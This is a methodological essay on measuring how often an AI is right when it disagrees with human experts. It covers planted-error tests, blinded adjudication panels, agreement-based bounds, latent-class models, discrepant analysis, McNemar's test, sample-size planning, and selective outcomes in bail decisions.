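Investigators can build test cases whose answers they know in advance. For example, they could insert a calculation error into some scientific papers, leave others unchanged, and ask an AI and expert reviewers which papers contain an error. When the AI and the reviewers disagree about a planted error, the investigators know who is right.

When investigators test an AI by planting errors in some papers, the papers they leave unchanged may still contain real errors. If the AI reports an error in one of these, somebody has to check it before counting it as a false alarm. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. And because the investigators choose how many papers to alter, errors may be far more common in the test than in practice, which would make the AI's warnings look more reliable than they are.

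Another option is to test an AI on old questions that experts once agreed on and that later evidence has settled. These questions involve real disagreements, but it is easy to choose a misleading set of them. Suppose experts had a consensus on 100 yes-or-no questions in 2000, and later evidence overturned 10 of their answers. An investigator who remembers the 10 famous reversals and tests an AI only on those will find that it is right every time it contradicts the old consensus. On all 100 questions, an AI that always contradicted the consensus would be right 10% of the time. Investigators can avoid this bias by listing the questions that were open on a certain date before looking up how any of them turned out.

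The AI may also have read the answer during training. An investigator who wants to test its judgment rather than its memory needs a model trained only on material from before the question was settled. The ECDSA puzzle avoided this problem because nobody had published the answer.

### Fresh panels of experts

Many disagreements can't be settled by an outcome, an instrument or a computation, so an investigator may have to ask a fresh panel of experts.

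The panel shouldn't know which answer came from the AI. The AI's writing style may identify it even with the names removed, so the investigator should put both answers into the same format and present them in random order. Including some cases where the AI and the original experts agreed also helps keep the panel from assuming that every case is disputed. If possible, the panel should have information that the original experts lacked, such as later scans or the patient's full history, because otherwise its members are only giving another opinion on the same evidence.

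Hiding the source of each answer prevents favouritism but not shared errors. Adjudicators who learned from the same textbooks as the original experts may repeat their mistakes without knowing whose answer they are endorsing. Adjudicators who read the AI's reasoning may have the opposite problem if it is persuasive but wrong. The table shows how each could affect the 60 disagreements in the 1,000-case example, using made-up rates:

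| Adjudicator | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | Disagreements in which the AI appears right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Often repeats the experts' mistakes | 40% | 10% | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Often persuaded by the AI's reasoning | 90% | 40% | 34 of 60 (57%) |

An investigator can correct for this by first testing the adjudicator on disagreements with known answers. This test shows how often the adjudicator sides with the AI when the AI is right (a share *s*) and when it is wrong (a share *f*). If the adjudicator then sides with the AI in a share *v* of the disagreements being studied, the AI is actually right in (*v* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) of them. For the adjudicator in the last row, this is (0.567 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4), which gives the correct answer of one third.

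The correction works badly when the adjudicator can hardly tell good AI answers from bad ones. For the second judges in Berger and colleagues' data, *s* was 71% and *f* was 53%, so an error of one percentage point in *v* changes the corrected figure by more than five points.

Whether adjudicators should see the AI's reasoning depends on whether they can check it. Hiding the timestamp procedure from Valsorda would have been pointless, since running it was the test. A radiologist may have no comparable way to test a fluent explanation of why a shadow is a tumour, and the mammography readers who dropped correct findings after seeing the AI's output show that experts can be swayed. A reasonable compromise is to record the panel's verdict before it sees any reasoning, show it both sides' reasoning, record a second verdict, and publish both verdicts.

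A panel's verdict is also less informative when its members are divided. Elangovan and colleagues analysed 500 chest X-rays for which the majority answer of five radiologists counted as correct. Three other radiologists, tested on the same X-rays, matched that answer about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time when they were split 3–2.

When a narrow majority decides the right answer, a weak judge can look as good as a strong one. Spotting medical devices in the X-rays was scored on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. The three radiologists scored more than 22 points higher than Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 where the five were unanimous, but slightly lower than the AI models where the five were split 3–2. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

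A second panel would sometimes reverse the first one's verdict, more often when experts are closely divided. If 60% of similarly trained radiologists would report a finding, a new panel of five independent members would vote against it 32% of the time, compared with less than 1% if 90% would report it.

Using a panel of several AI models doesn't prevent shared errors, as the nine models Kohli tested show. If the AI being evaluated made the same mistakes as the panel, the panel would confirm them. Kohli used the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the answer key, so the experiment can't count cases where the models were right and most of the annotators were wrong.

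### What agreement alone can show

Without a reference standard, an investigator may have only the AI's and the experts' answers. Comparing these answers can't establish who is the better judge, as Elga's horse-race example illustrates, but if the AI and the experts often disagree, they can't both be highly accurate.

An AI and a panel that disagree in 6% of cases can't both have error rates below 3%, because their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. But the AI could be wrong in all of those cases, or the panel could, or the errors could be divided in any other way. The disagreement rate also leaves out cases where both give the same wrong answer, which could make both error rates much higher.

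*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to questions with several possible answers. The method starts with every possible answer key and every possible score for each judge, then discards the combinations that conflict with the judges' actual answers. For example, if a judge answers yes to 4 questions and no to 6, then 0 to 4 of the yes answers and 0 to 6 of the no answers could be right, which leaves 35 of the 286 possible combinations.

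Comparing how often two judges give each answer can show that at least one is performing badly. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, the creators of a chatbot benchmark and GPT-4 each judged the same 25 pairs of replies. The creators preferred the first reply 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Suppose both judges correctly identified at least a share *x* of the pairs that truly belong in each category. The number of pairs that belong in a category then can't exceed the smaller of the two judges' counts divided by *x*. The smaller counts are 4, 10 and 3, which add up to 17. The total of 25 therefore can't exceed 17/*x*, so *x* can't exceed 68%.

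At least one grader therefore got no more than 68% right in at least one category, although the counts don't show which one. Corrada-Emmanuel gives a stricter limit of 46%, but this seems to be a mistake. An answer key with 6 first replies, 15 second replies and 4 ties would fit the same counts and let both graders get at least two thirds right in every category.

Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from experts who disagree should publish a limit of this kind, to show how accurate the experts could possibly have been. It would be a useful warning, but it can't detect a mistake that all the experts made. If two judges always agree, the limit doesn't rule out any combination of scores, including zero for both.

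### Estimating accuracy from three judges

With a third judge and some strong assumptions, an investigator can calculate how accurate each judge is without knowing any correct answers. The questions must have yes-or-no answers, the judges' errors must be independent, and each judge must be about equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no.

Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, their agreement rate is *c* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). To simplify this, we can write each judge's accuracy as a margin over chance, *u* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Then 2*c* − 1 = *u*₁*u*₂. Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown margins.

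Suppose an AI agrees with each of two experts in 74% of cases, and the experts agree with each other in 68%:

1. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48 for each pair that includes the AI and 0.36 for the pair of experts.
2. The AI's margin is the square root of 0.48 × 0.48/0.36, which is 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%.
3. Each expert's margin is the square root of 0.48 × 0.36/0.48, which is 0.6, so their accuracy is 80%.

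*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this calculation to estimate the accuracy of noisy sources of training labels. The calculation gives the size of each judge's margin but not whether the judge is above or below chance, because the agreement rates would stay the same if every judge's accuracy were reversed, for example from 90% to 10%. The investigator therefore has to assume that the judges are better than chance. The estimates are also unreliable when one of the judges is barely better than a coin flip. Halving the weakest judge's margin makes the paper's upper bound on the estimation error 32 times larger.

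A bigger problem is that experts often share errors. In the example, independent experts with 80% accuracy would both be wrong in 4% of cases and agree with each other in 68%. If they were both wrong in 10% instead, they would agree in 80%. Their accuracies, the AI's accuracy and its agreement with each expert could all stay the same, but the calculation would now estimate the AI's accuracy at about 81% and the experts' at about 89%, wrongly ranking the experts above the AI. It would also imply that the AI was right in 35% of its disagreements with either expert, when the true figure is 69%.

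This happens because the calculation treats agreement with the other judges as a sign of accuracy. It ranks the AI above the experts only if the AI agrees with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other. An AI that avoids a mistake common to the experts will therefore appear less accurate.

The agreement rates can't show how many errors the experts share. If the AI's errors are independent of theirs and the two experts are equally accurate, every row of this table fits the same agreement rates of 74%, 74% and 80%:

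| Cases in which both experts are wrong | Experts' accuracy | AI's accuracy | AI right in its disagreements with one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (independent errors) | 89% | 81% | 35% |
| 5% | 85% | 84% | 49% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 69% |
| 15% | 75% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing the AI to share errors with the experts would add still more possibilities.

Adding judges also adds ways for them to share errors. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) explains that fully describing how 13 classifiers err, alone and together, requires 8,191 separate rates. The paper assumes the classifiers err independently so that it has to estimate only 13.

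The calculated answer sometimes hints that the judges' errors aren't independent. On a finite set of questions, a judge's true accuracy must be a fraction, such as 80 out of 100. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that a calculation that leaves an unresolved square root therefore can't be exactly right. In the misleading version of the example, the experts' estimated margin is √0.6, which can't be written as a fraction. But even judges who are independent in the long run will share slightly more or fewer errors than expected in any one sample, so this hint can't distinguish a trivial departure from independence from a serious one.

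### Latent-class models

Latent-class models estimate accuracy when the correct answers are unknown, or latent. Unlike the three-judge calculation, they can allow for judges who are better at recognising one answer than another.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an early version in 1979, and Corrada-Emmanuel credits them with first addressing how to grade doctors without knowing the truth about their cases. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains, their model estimates how common each answer is and how often each judge confuses one answer with another, assuming that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. A typical procedure is to:

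1. Treat the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates from those provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Weighting judges by their accuracy can improve on a simple vote when one judge is much better than the others, but it helps less when many of them make the same mistakes. The majority vote of Kohli's panel of models was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the models had made their errors independently. The Dawid–Skene method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap.

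Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs only two judges, so it could be applied directly to an AI and a panel of experts. Two judges answering yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. The shares of the four must add up to 100%, so they provide three independent pieces of information. But there are five unknowns: the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. A second group of cases provides three more pieces of information and adds only one unknown, its own base rate, making six of each.

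*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions for this to work. The base rates must differ between the two groups, each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and the tests' errors must be independent given the true disease status. Mammograms from a screening programme and a specialist clinic would meet the first condition, because their base rates are very different. They would probably not meet the second, because radiologists seem to report cancer more readily when they see more of it.

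Latent-class models are well established in veterinary medicine, where the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends them for validating diagnostic tests. Even there, *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the estimates depend partly on which model the researcher chooses.

With three judges and one group of cases, there are seven unknowns and seven pieces of information, so none is left to test whether the judges' errors are independent. A fourth judge provides some spare information, but it may not be enough. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which tended to make the same errors in people who had the disease. They then fitted a model that assumed independence.

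The model usually overestimated the sensitivity of the two tests that shared errors, by a median of 9 percentage points and in some cases by about 40. It also tended to underestimate the specificity of the other two. If the first two tests were experts with similar training and one of the others were an AI, the model would tend to overrate the experts and count some of the AI's correct "no" answers as mistakes.

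Standard checks detected that something was wrong with the model in 65% to 74% of the data sets, but identified the right pair of tests in only 10% to 12%. In 50% to 65%, they wrongly suggested that the other two tests shared errors. A researcher who relied on these checks would often correct the wrong part of the model.

Researchers can estimate accuracy better if they know in advance which judges are likely to share errors. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that telling the model which pairs of tests shared errors made its estimates substantially better than assuming independence, although the results still varied. When the model had to search for the pairs itself, it did reasonably well if tests shared errors only on people with the disease or only on people without it, but it often failed to reach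 a stable answer in more complicated situations. For an AI and a group of experts, knowing who trained together or relies on the same evidence could help researchers choose the pairs, but they would need some cases with known answers to measure how many errors the judges share.

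## Choosing which cases to check and how many

A CT scan, a biopsy or a panel's verdict usually costs far more than running the AI, so investigators often can't check every case. The cases they choose to check determine what they can estimate. Suppose an AI and a panel answer 100,000 yes-or-no questions in the same proportions as in the 1,000-case example, with 6,000 disagreements and 94,000 agreements. An investigator could use any of these designs:

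| Design | Cases to check | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Check every case | 100,000 | Everything, including shared errors and each side's overall accuracy |
| Check all disagreements | 6,000 | *q* (the share of disagreements in which the AI is right) and the gap between the two accuracies |
| Check a random sample of each, such as 400 disagreements and 1,000 agreements | 1,400 | Everything, but with a margin of error |

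### What disagreements alone can show

Rearranging the yes-or-no formula gives the accuracy gap, *a* − *h* = *d*(2*q* − 1). If the investigator checks the 6,000 disagreements and finds that the AI was right in 2,000, *q* is one third and the gap is 0.06 × (−1/3), or −2 percentage points. Checking the agreements couldn't change *q* or the gap.

A sample of the disagreements is often enough to estimate the gap, because any error in *q* is multiplied by 2*d*. With a disagreement rate of 6%, an estimate of *q* that is 10 points too high makes the gap only 1.2 points too high. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this to test whether an updated AI model is worse than the version it replaces. The two versions typically agree in 80% to 99.9% of cases. Some updates could be tested without any correct answers, because two models that disagree in 1% of cases can't differ in accuracy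 by more than one percentage point. For the rest, the test needed a median of 327 correct answers when it used only disagreements, compared with 2,906 when it used cases chosen at random.

Checking only the disagreements doesn't reveal either side's overall accuracy, because it misses the errors they share. In the 100,000 cases, the disagreements include 4,000 of the AI's errors, so its accuracy is 96% if there are no shared errors and lower if there are any. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* compared two AI models on 321 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models agreed on 257 questions, and 13 of those shared answers were wrong. Checking only the disagreements and assuming the other answers were right would have overestimated both models' accuracy by 4 percentage points.

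Outside information can sometimes replace checks on the cases where the AI and the panel agree. If the investigator already knows that the panel is right in 97% of these cases, the panel made 3,000 errors. Only 2,000 of them appear as disagreements, so the AI made the other 1,000 errors too, and its accuracy is 95%. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, use a similar idea to cut the number of human checks by over 90% in simulations. Their method requires a baseline algorithm of known accuracy and an assumption about how common the condition is. If those figures came from a different mix of cases, the result could be wrong.

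On some scores, which side did better depends partly on the cases where the two sides agree. One such score is F1, which is twice the number of correct "yes" answers, divided by the number of "yes" answers plus the number of truly positive cases. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them truly positive. Two models both say yes to three items and no to four. On the other three, the first model says yes and the second says no, and only one of the three is positive. The second model is therefore right about one more item than the first, wherever the other three positives are. If both models said yes to those three positives, the second model also has the higher F1 (0.86 against 0.80). If both said no to them, the first model has the higher F1 (0.20 against 0).

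Resolving this kind of uncertainty may take few extra checks. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared 3,200 pairs of models on batches of 500 items. They first checked an average of about 55 disagreements. With the most efficient order they tried, they then needed to check only about 20 agreements to pick a model whose F1 was within 0.01 of the better one's.

### Adding a sample of agreements

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises companies seeking approval for medical tests. When a company can't apply the reference standard to every patient, the guidance suggests applying it to a random subset, or to all disagreements and a random sample of agreements. It warns that the usual accuracy formulas then give biased results.

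The bias arises because disagreements make up a much larger share of the checked cases than of all cases. Suppose the investigator with 100,000 cases checks 400 disagreements and 1,000 agreements, and the AI is right in 133 and 989 of them, respectively. The AI was right in 80% of the 1,400 checked cases, but weighting each group by its share of all cases gives an estimated overall accuracy of 95%: 0.06 × 133/400 + 0.94 × 989/1,000 ≈ 0.95.

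This design has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for *q* and 0.7 points for the AI's overall accuracy. Checking 1,400 randomly chosen cases instead would give margins of about 10 and 1.1 points, because only about 84 of them would be disagreements.

*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows how to calculate margins of error for such designs. In its made-up example, an old and a new test are run on 3,000 specimens, and a perfect test is then run on 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results. Judged against the old test, the new one has a sensitivity of 90%. The 800 checks raise that estimate to 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that checking specimens at random would have taken about 1,450 checks to reach the same precision.

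A small sample of agreements can miss rare shared errors. If an investigator checks *n* agreements and finds no shared errors, the true rate among agreements could still be as high as about 3/*n*. With 100 checks, that is 3%, or about 2,800 shared errors in the 100,000-case example, which actually has 1,000.

### Discrepant analysis in laboratories

In the 1990s, new tests could detect infections by copying the organism's DNA. Laboratories often evaluated them against culture, in which a technician tries to grow the organism from a specimen. Culture misses some infections, so a better test would be marked wrong for finding them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical case in which a faulty reference test makes a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appear to have a sensitivity of 67%.

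Many laboratories tried to solve this with discrepant analysis. They retested only the specimens on which the old and new tests differed, changed the answer key where the retest contradicted the old test, and then recalculated the new test's accuracy.

The FDA guidance points out that the new test would appear to agree better with the answer key even if a coin toss replaced the retest. Suppose an old test is positive for 100 of 1,000 specimens, and the new test gives the opposite result for 20 of those 100 and for 20 of the other 900.

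1. If the old test is the answer key, the new test has a sensitivity of 80 in 100 (80%) and a specificity of 880 in 900 (97.8%).
2. Someone tosses a coin for each of the 40 discrepant specimens. On average, the coin favours the new test in 10 of each 20.
3. After those 20 corrections to the answer key, the new test has a sensitivity of 90 in 100 (90%) and a specificity of 890 in 900 (98.9%).

The coin contains no information about the specimens, but using it to resolve disagreements makes the new test look better. This is because some disagreements can become agreements, while nobody retests the agreements to see whether any should count against the new test.

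A perfect retest doesn't remove the bias. In the FDA's example, a new and an old test disagree on 9 of 220 patients, and a reference standard shows that the new test was right in 8 of the 9. Both tests are also wrong about 7 patients on whom they agree, 6 of whom have the disease. Discrepant analysis never finds these errors:

| | True value for the new test | Using the old test as the answer key | After discrepant analysis |
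|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |

The critics also objected on principle. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, calls the method unscientific because the new test's results affect the standard used to judge it. A specimen is rechecked only if the new test contradicts the old one.

Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that relying on an imperfect answer key alone could be worse. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* found that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than when culture alone was the answer key, although the sensitivity estimates were less dependable. Similarly, in the FDA's example, discrepant analysis brought the specificity estimate closer to the truth but moved the sensitivity estimate much further away. The defenders were right that an imperfect answer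 key also causes bias, but checking a sample of the agreements deals with both that bias and the bias from discrepant analysis.

The FDA calls discrepant analysis "a more complicated wrong solution" and advises companies not to report accuracy figures revised this way. It also says that resolving the disagreements can show which test is right more often but not how much more often. That claim is too strong if it refers to the accuracy gap. In the 220-patient example, the new test is right for 7 more patients than the old one, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, however many errors they share. Resolving the disagreements doesn't reveal the ratio of their errors, which would be 1 to 8 if they shared no errors but is actually 8 to 15.

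Some researchers still use versions of the method. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026), a laboratory compared two tests for respiratory viruses, ran a third test on stored samples where they differed, and took the majority result as correct. When the first two tests agreed, a third result couldn't have changed the majority, so any error they shared was counted as correct. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review, reports that methodologists typically advise against this practice.

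Investigating disagreements is harmless if researchers keep the results separate from the original accuracy figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* keeps them separate for a joint-fluid test. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* does the same for GPT-5.2, which extracted symptoms and other features from clinical notes. The researchers reviewed its apparent false positives after finalizing the answer key and didn't recalculate its scores.

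### McNemar's test

An AI may be right in more than half of a study's disagreements just by luck. McNemar's test checks for this by comparing the results with a series of fair coin tosses. If the AI is right in *b* disagreements and the experts are right in *c*, the test calculates (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). A value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time if the AI and the experts were equally accurate.

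In the original 1,000-case example, the AI wins 20 disagreements and the panel wins 40, which gives 400/60, or 6.7. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. In the FDA's example, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 in nine fair tosses is 3.9%.

Because agreements cancel out, the result would be the same if the 60 disagreements came from 100,000 cases instead of 1,000, but the accuracy gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.02. A result that is unlikely to arise from luck alone can therefore still reflect a small gap.

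The test also doesn't give the size of *q*. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* applied the test to software that searches medical records for delays in care and drug overdoses. The system beat a plain language model in all 34 of their disagreements about delays. That practically rules out luck, but the system's long-run share of wins could still be as low as about 90%. The system had no disagreements with a third system, so the test had no data for that comparison.

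### How many disagreements are enough

An investigator who checks all of last year's disagreements at a hospital against a reliable reference standard knows how often the AI was right in them. Using that figure to estimate how often the AI will be right in future disagreements adds a margin of error, which depends mainly on the number of disagreements checked.

An AI fact-checker called SAFE was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements with human annotators. The 95% interval for the share of such disagreements it would get right in the long run is roughly 67% to 83%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many disagreements, so 304 right out of 400 would give roughly 72% to 80%.

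To plan a study, an investigator can start from the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose the AI is right in 60% of disagreements, and the investigator wants an 80% chance of showing that this is different from 50%. Statisticians call this chance the study's power. The number of disagreements needed is approximately:

((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² = 194

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the AI and the experts disagree in 3% of cases, finding 194 disagreements takes about 6,500 cases. The number rises quickly as the share gets closer to one half:

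| AI's true share of disagreements | Disagreements needed | Cases needed at a 3% disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 26,100 |
| 60% | 194 | 6,500 |
| 70% | 47 | 1,600 |

Only the disagreements need checking against a reference standard. The other cases need only an answer from each side, which takes little work if the experts' answers are already on file and the investigator can run the AI on the same records. At a disagreement rate of 3%, a *q* of 60% means the AI is 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the experts. An investigator who measured the two accuracies on separate sets of cases would need to check about 19,500 cases for each side to detect that gap, assuming the AI and the experts are each right about 95% of the time.

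### Many readers, few cases

Having several experts read the same scans produces many disagreements from few cases. But if ten radiologists contradict the AI on one yes-or-no question about one scan, the AI is either right against all ten or wrong against all ten, so the investigator learns only whether the AI was right on one case.

Suppose ten radiologists all contradict the AI on the same 20 scans, and the AI is right about 12 of them. Treating this as 120 wins in 200 disagreements gives an interval of 53% to 67%, which seems to show that the AI is usually right. Treating it as 12 wins in 20 cases gives 39% to 78%, which is too wide to show that. Adding readers helps estimate how often a typical expert would contradict the AI on those scans, but not how the AI would do on other scans.

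In practice, the number of experts who contradict the AI varies from case to case. To account for this, an investigator can repeatedly draw cases at random from the study, keeping all the readings of each case together, and recalculate *q* each time. The spread of the results gives the margin of error.

Several images from one patient cause a milder form of the same problem, and the formula for the effective number of votes also works here. If 90 disagreements come from 30 patients, three from each, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.4, the 90 disagreements count as 90/(1 + 2 × 0.4) = 50 independent ones.

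### A separate sample for each direction

A random sample of all disagreements may contain very few of the rarer type. In the rib fracture study by Huang and colleagues, the AI alone reported a fracture in 1,357 cases and the radiologist alone did in 148. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 of the 148, so the estimate for that group could have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. Drawing 100 cases from each group would be better.

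The investigator then has to weight the two results by group size to get an overall figure. The first group is about nine times larger, so if the AI were right in 40% of the first group and 70% of the second, it would be right in about 43% of all disagreements. A simple average of the two results would give 55%.

Estimating accuracy separately for each direction of disagreement can require a much larger study. If one disagreement in ten is in the rarer direction and the disagreement rate is 3%, investigators need about 65,000 cases to find 194 disagreements in that direction. They also need large samples when one side is rarely right. In the Swedish screening trial, doctors found cancer in 1% of the women flagged only by the AI. At that rate, a random sample of 200 such women would have a 13% chance of containing no cancers.

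### Why famous successes don't give a rate

Suppose one AI contradicts experts 60 times and another does so 1,000 times, and each is right 50 times. If only the successes become known, the two have identical public records, even though the first was right in 83% of its disagreements and the second in 5%.

Mathematics has many such successes. Nature reported in 2026 that an OpenAI model had solved problem 1196 in a collection of open problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier attempts had reportedly begun by restating the problem in terms of probability, while the model worked with it in its original form. This is good evidence that an AI can succeed with an approach that experts had passed over, but it doesn't show how often such approaches fail.

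Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". It cites a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that people announce successes and not failures. They also often leave out how many attempts they made and how much mathematicians helped the AI.

A log of every attempt, including failures, lets readers calculate a success rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, from early 2026, describes both a celebrated proof and a new database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, in which only 1% to 2% had succeeded. Later models may succeed at a different rate. The figure also doesn't measure how often AI is right when it contradicts experts, since most attempts to solve an open problem don't contradict anyone.

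The same problem affects stories about AI finding tumours that doctors had missed, and stories about absurd AI mistakes. The remedy, as with old questions that experts once agreed on, is to list the cases before learning how any of them turned out.

### What a study should report

Existing guidelines cover much of what readers need. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a tool for assessing bias in comparisons such as AI against clinicians. Reviewers who use it ask whether both sides judged the same cases and whether either had access to the other's answers. The STARD guidelines ask for a table of the test's results against the reference standard, but *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a 2025 review, found that many studies didn't report enough numbers to build one.

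Even that table isn't enough to calculate *q*, because it doesn't show which of the AI's errors the experts shared. Readers need a three-way table of the AI's answers, the experts' answers and the reference standard, along with:

- who the experts were, how the study combined their answers, and what counted as a contradiction
- where the cases came from, how common the condition was, and which version of the AI answered
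- whether each side answered without seeing the other's answer
- how many disagreements there were in each direction, how many the researchers checked, and how they chose them
- what the reference standard was, and whether the people applying it knew which answer came from the AI
- how often the AI, the experts or neither was right in each direction, with intervals that allow for repeated readings of the same case
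- how many agreements the researchers checked, and how many shared errors they found
- which of these choices the researchers made before seeing the results

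## Disagreements whose outcome is seen only for some cases

A court can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them. When a bail judge and an algorithm disagree, the outcome is therefore known only for defendants the judge released and the algorithm would have jailed. Scoring just those cases leaves out the defendants the judge jailed and the algorithm would have released, and an algorithm can do far better in one direction of disagreement than in the other.

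Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem of seeing outcomes for only some cases. A court that doubles its records also doubles the number of jailed defendants in them, and it can't observe how those defendants would have behaved if released.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest, previous convictions and pending charges, then gave one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, and release for everyone else.

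By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it would have jailed, and jailed 12% of those it would have released. (The second group includes people who stayed in jail because they didn't pay the bail a judge had set.)

That works out to about 7,000 overrides, with judges releasing the defendant in 3,200 and jailing the defendant in 3,800. Misconduct can be observed only among the 3,200 who were released. The published rates imply that about 29% of them committed misconduct, so a judge who looked only at known outcomes would conclude that judges were right in 71% of their disagreements with the algorithm.

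But a judge who released people at random would also score well on this measure, because most defendants in any large group behave themselves. The measure also leaves out more than half of the overrides.

### How chance assignment helps

Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by using the fact that judges in this city worked rotating shifts. Among people arrested at the same time and place, it was close to random which judge handled which case. The method works like this:

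1. Take all the defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff. Because of the rotating shifts, every judge sees a similar mix of them.
2. Look for a judge who releases nearly all of them. The misconduct rate among the people this judge releases is close to the rate for the whole group, and it should also hold for the similar defendants who went before stricter judges.
3. If no judge releases everyone, plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge releases, and extend the line to 100%.

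In a made-up example, judges who release 80% of a group of defendants see misconduct in 10% of the people they release, while judges who release 90% see it in 12%. Extending that trend in a straight line to a 100% release rate gives 14 people committing misconduct out of every 100 defendants. The stricter judges release 80 of those 100, of whom 8 commit misconduct, so the other 6 must be among the 20 they jail. These judges are choosing well, because 30% of the people they jail would have committed misconduct, compared with 10% of those they release.

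The real judges did not choose this well. The extended line suggests that 13.8% of the defendants the algorithm would have released would commit misconduct if they were all free. The rate among those the judges did release was about 14.4%, so the rate among the 12% they jailed must have been about 10%. If the judges had been good at spotting dangerous people the algorithm had missed, the rate among those they jailed would have been higher than 14.4%.

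This gives a rough estimate of how often the algorithm was right in each direction, counting a jail recommendation as right if the defendant did commit misconduct or would have:

| Disagreement | Number | Outcome known? | Algorithm right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm advised jail, judge released | about 3,200 | Yes | 29% |
| Algorithm advised release, judge jailed | about 3,800 | No | about 90% |
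| Both directions | about 7,000 | | about 62% |

The known outcomes alone would suggest that the judges were usually right in these disagreements, but the full estimate suggests the algorithm was. The 90% is uncertain because a small error in the extended line greatly changes the result for a group as small as 12%. Allowing for sampling error, it could be from about 77% to 100%, which would put the algorithm's overall share between 55% and 68%.

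### Judge by judge

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, rather than calculating the share of overrides in which each side was right. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those defendants with the rate that would result from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. This avoids penalising a judge for being stricter or more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate, so any difference must come from ranking defendants differently.

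On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. At a fixed release rate, each extra released person who commits misconduct takes the place of someone who would have behaved, so the judge makes two mistakes. The judges released 83% of defendants, so the algorithm's decisions were more accurate by about 2 × 0.024 × 0.83, or 4 percentage points. With a disagreement rate of 18%, the algorithm was right in 1/2 + 0.04/0.36, or 61%, of disagreements by the yes-or-no formula. This closely matches the table, although both figures depend on the same extended lines.

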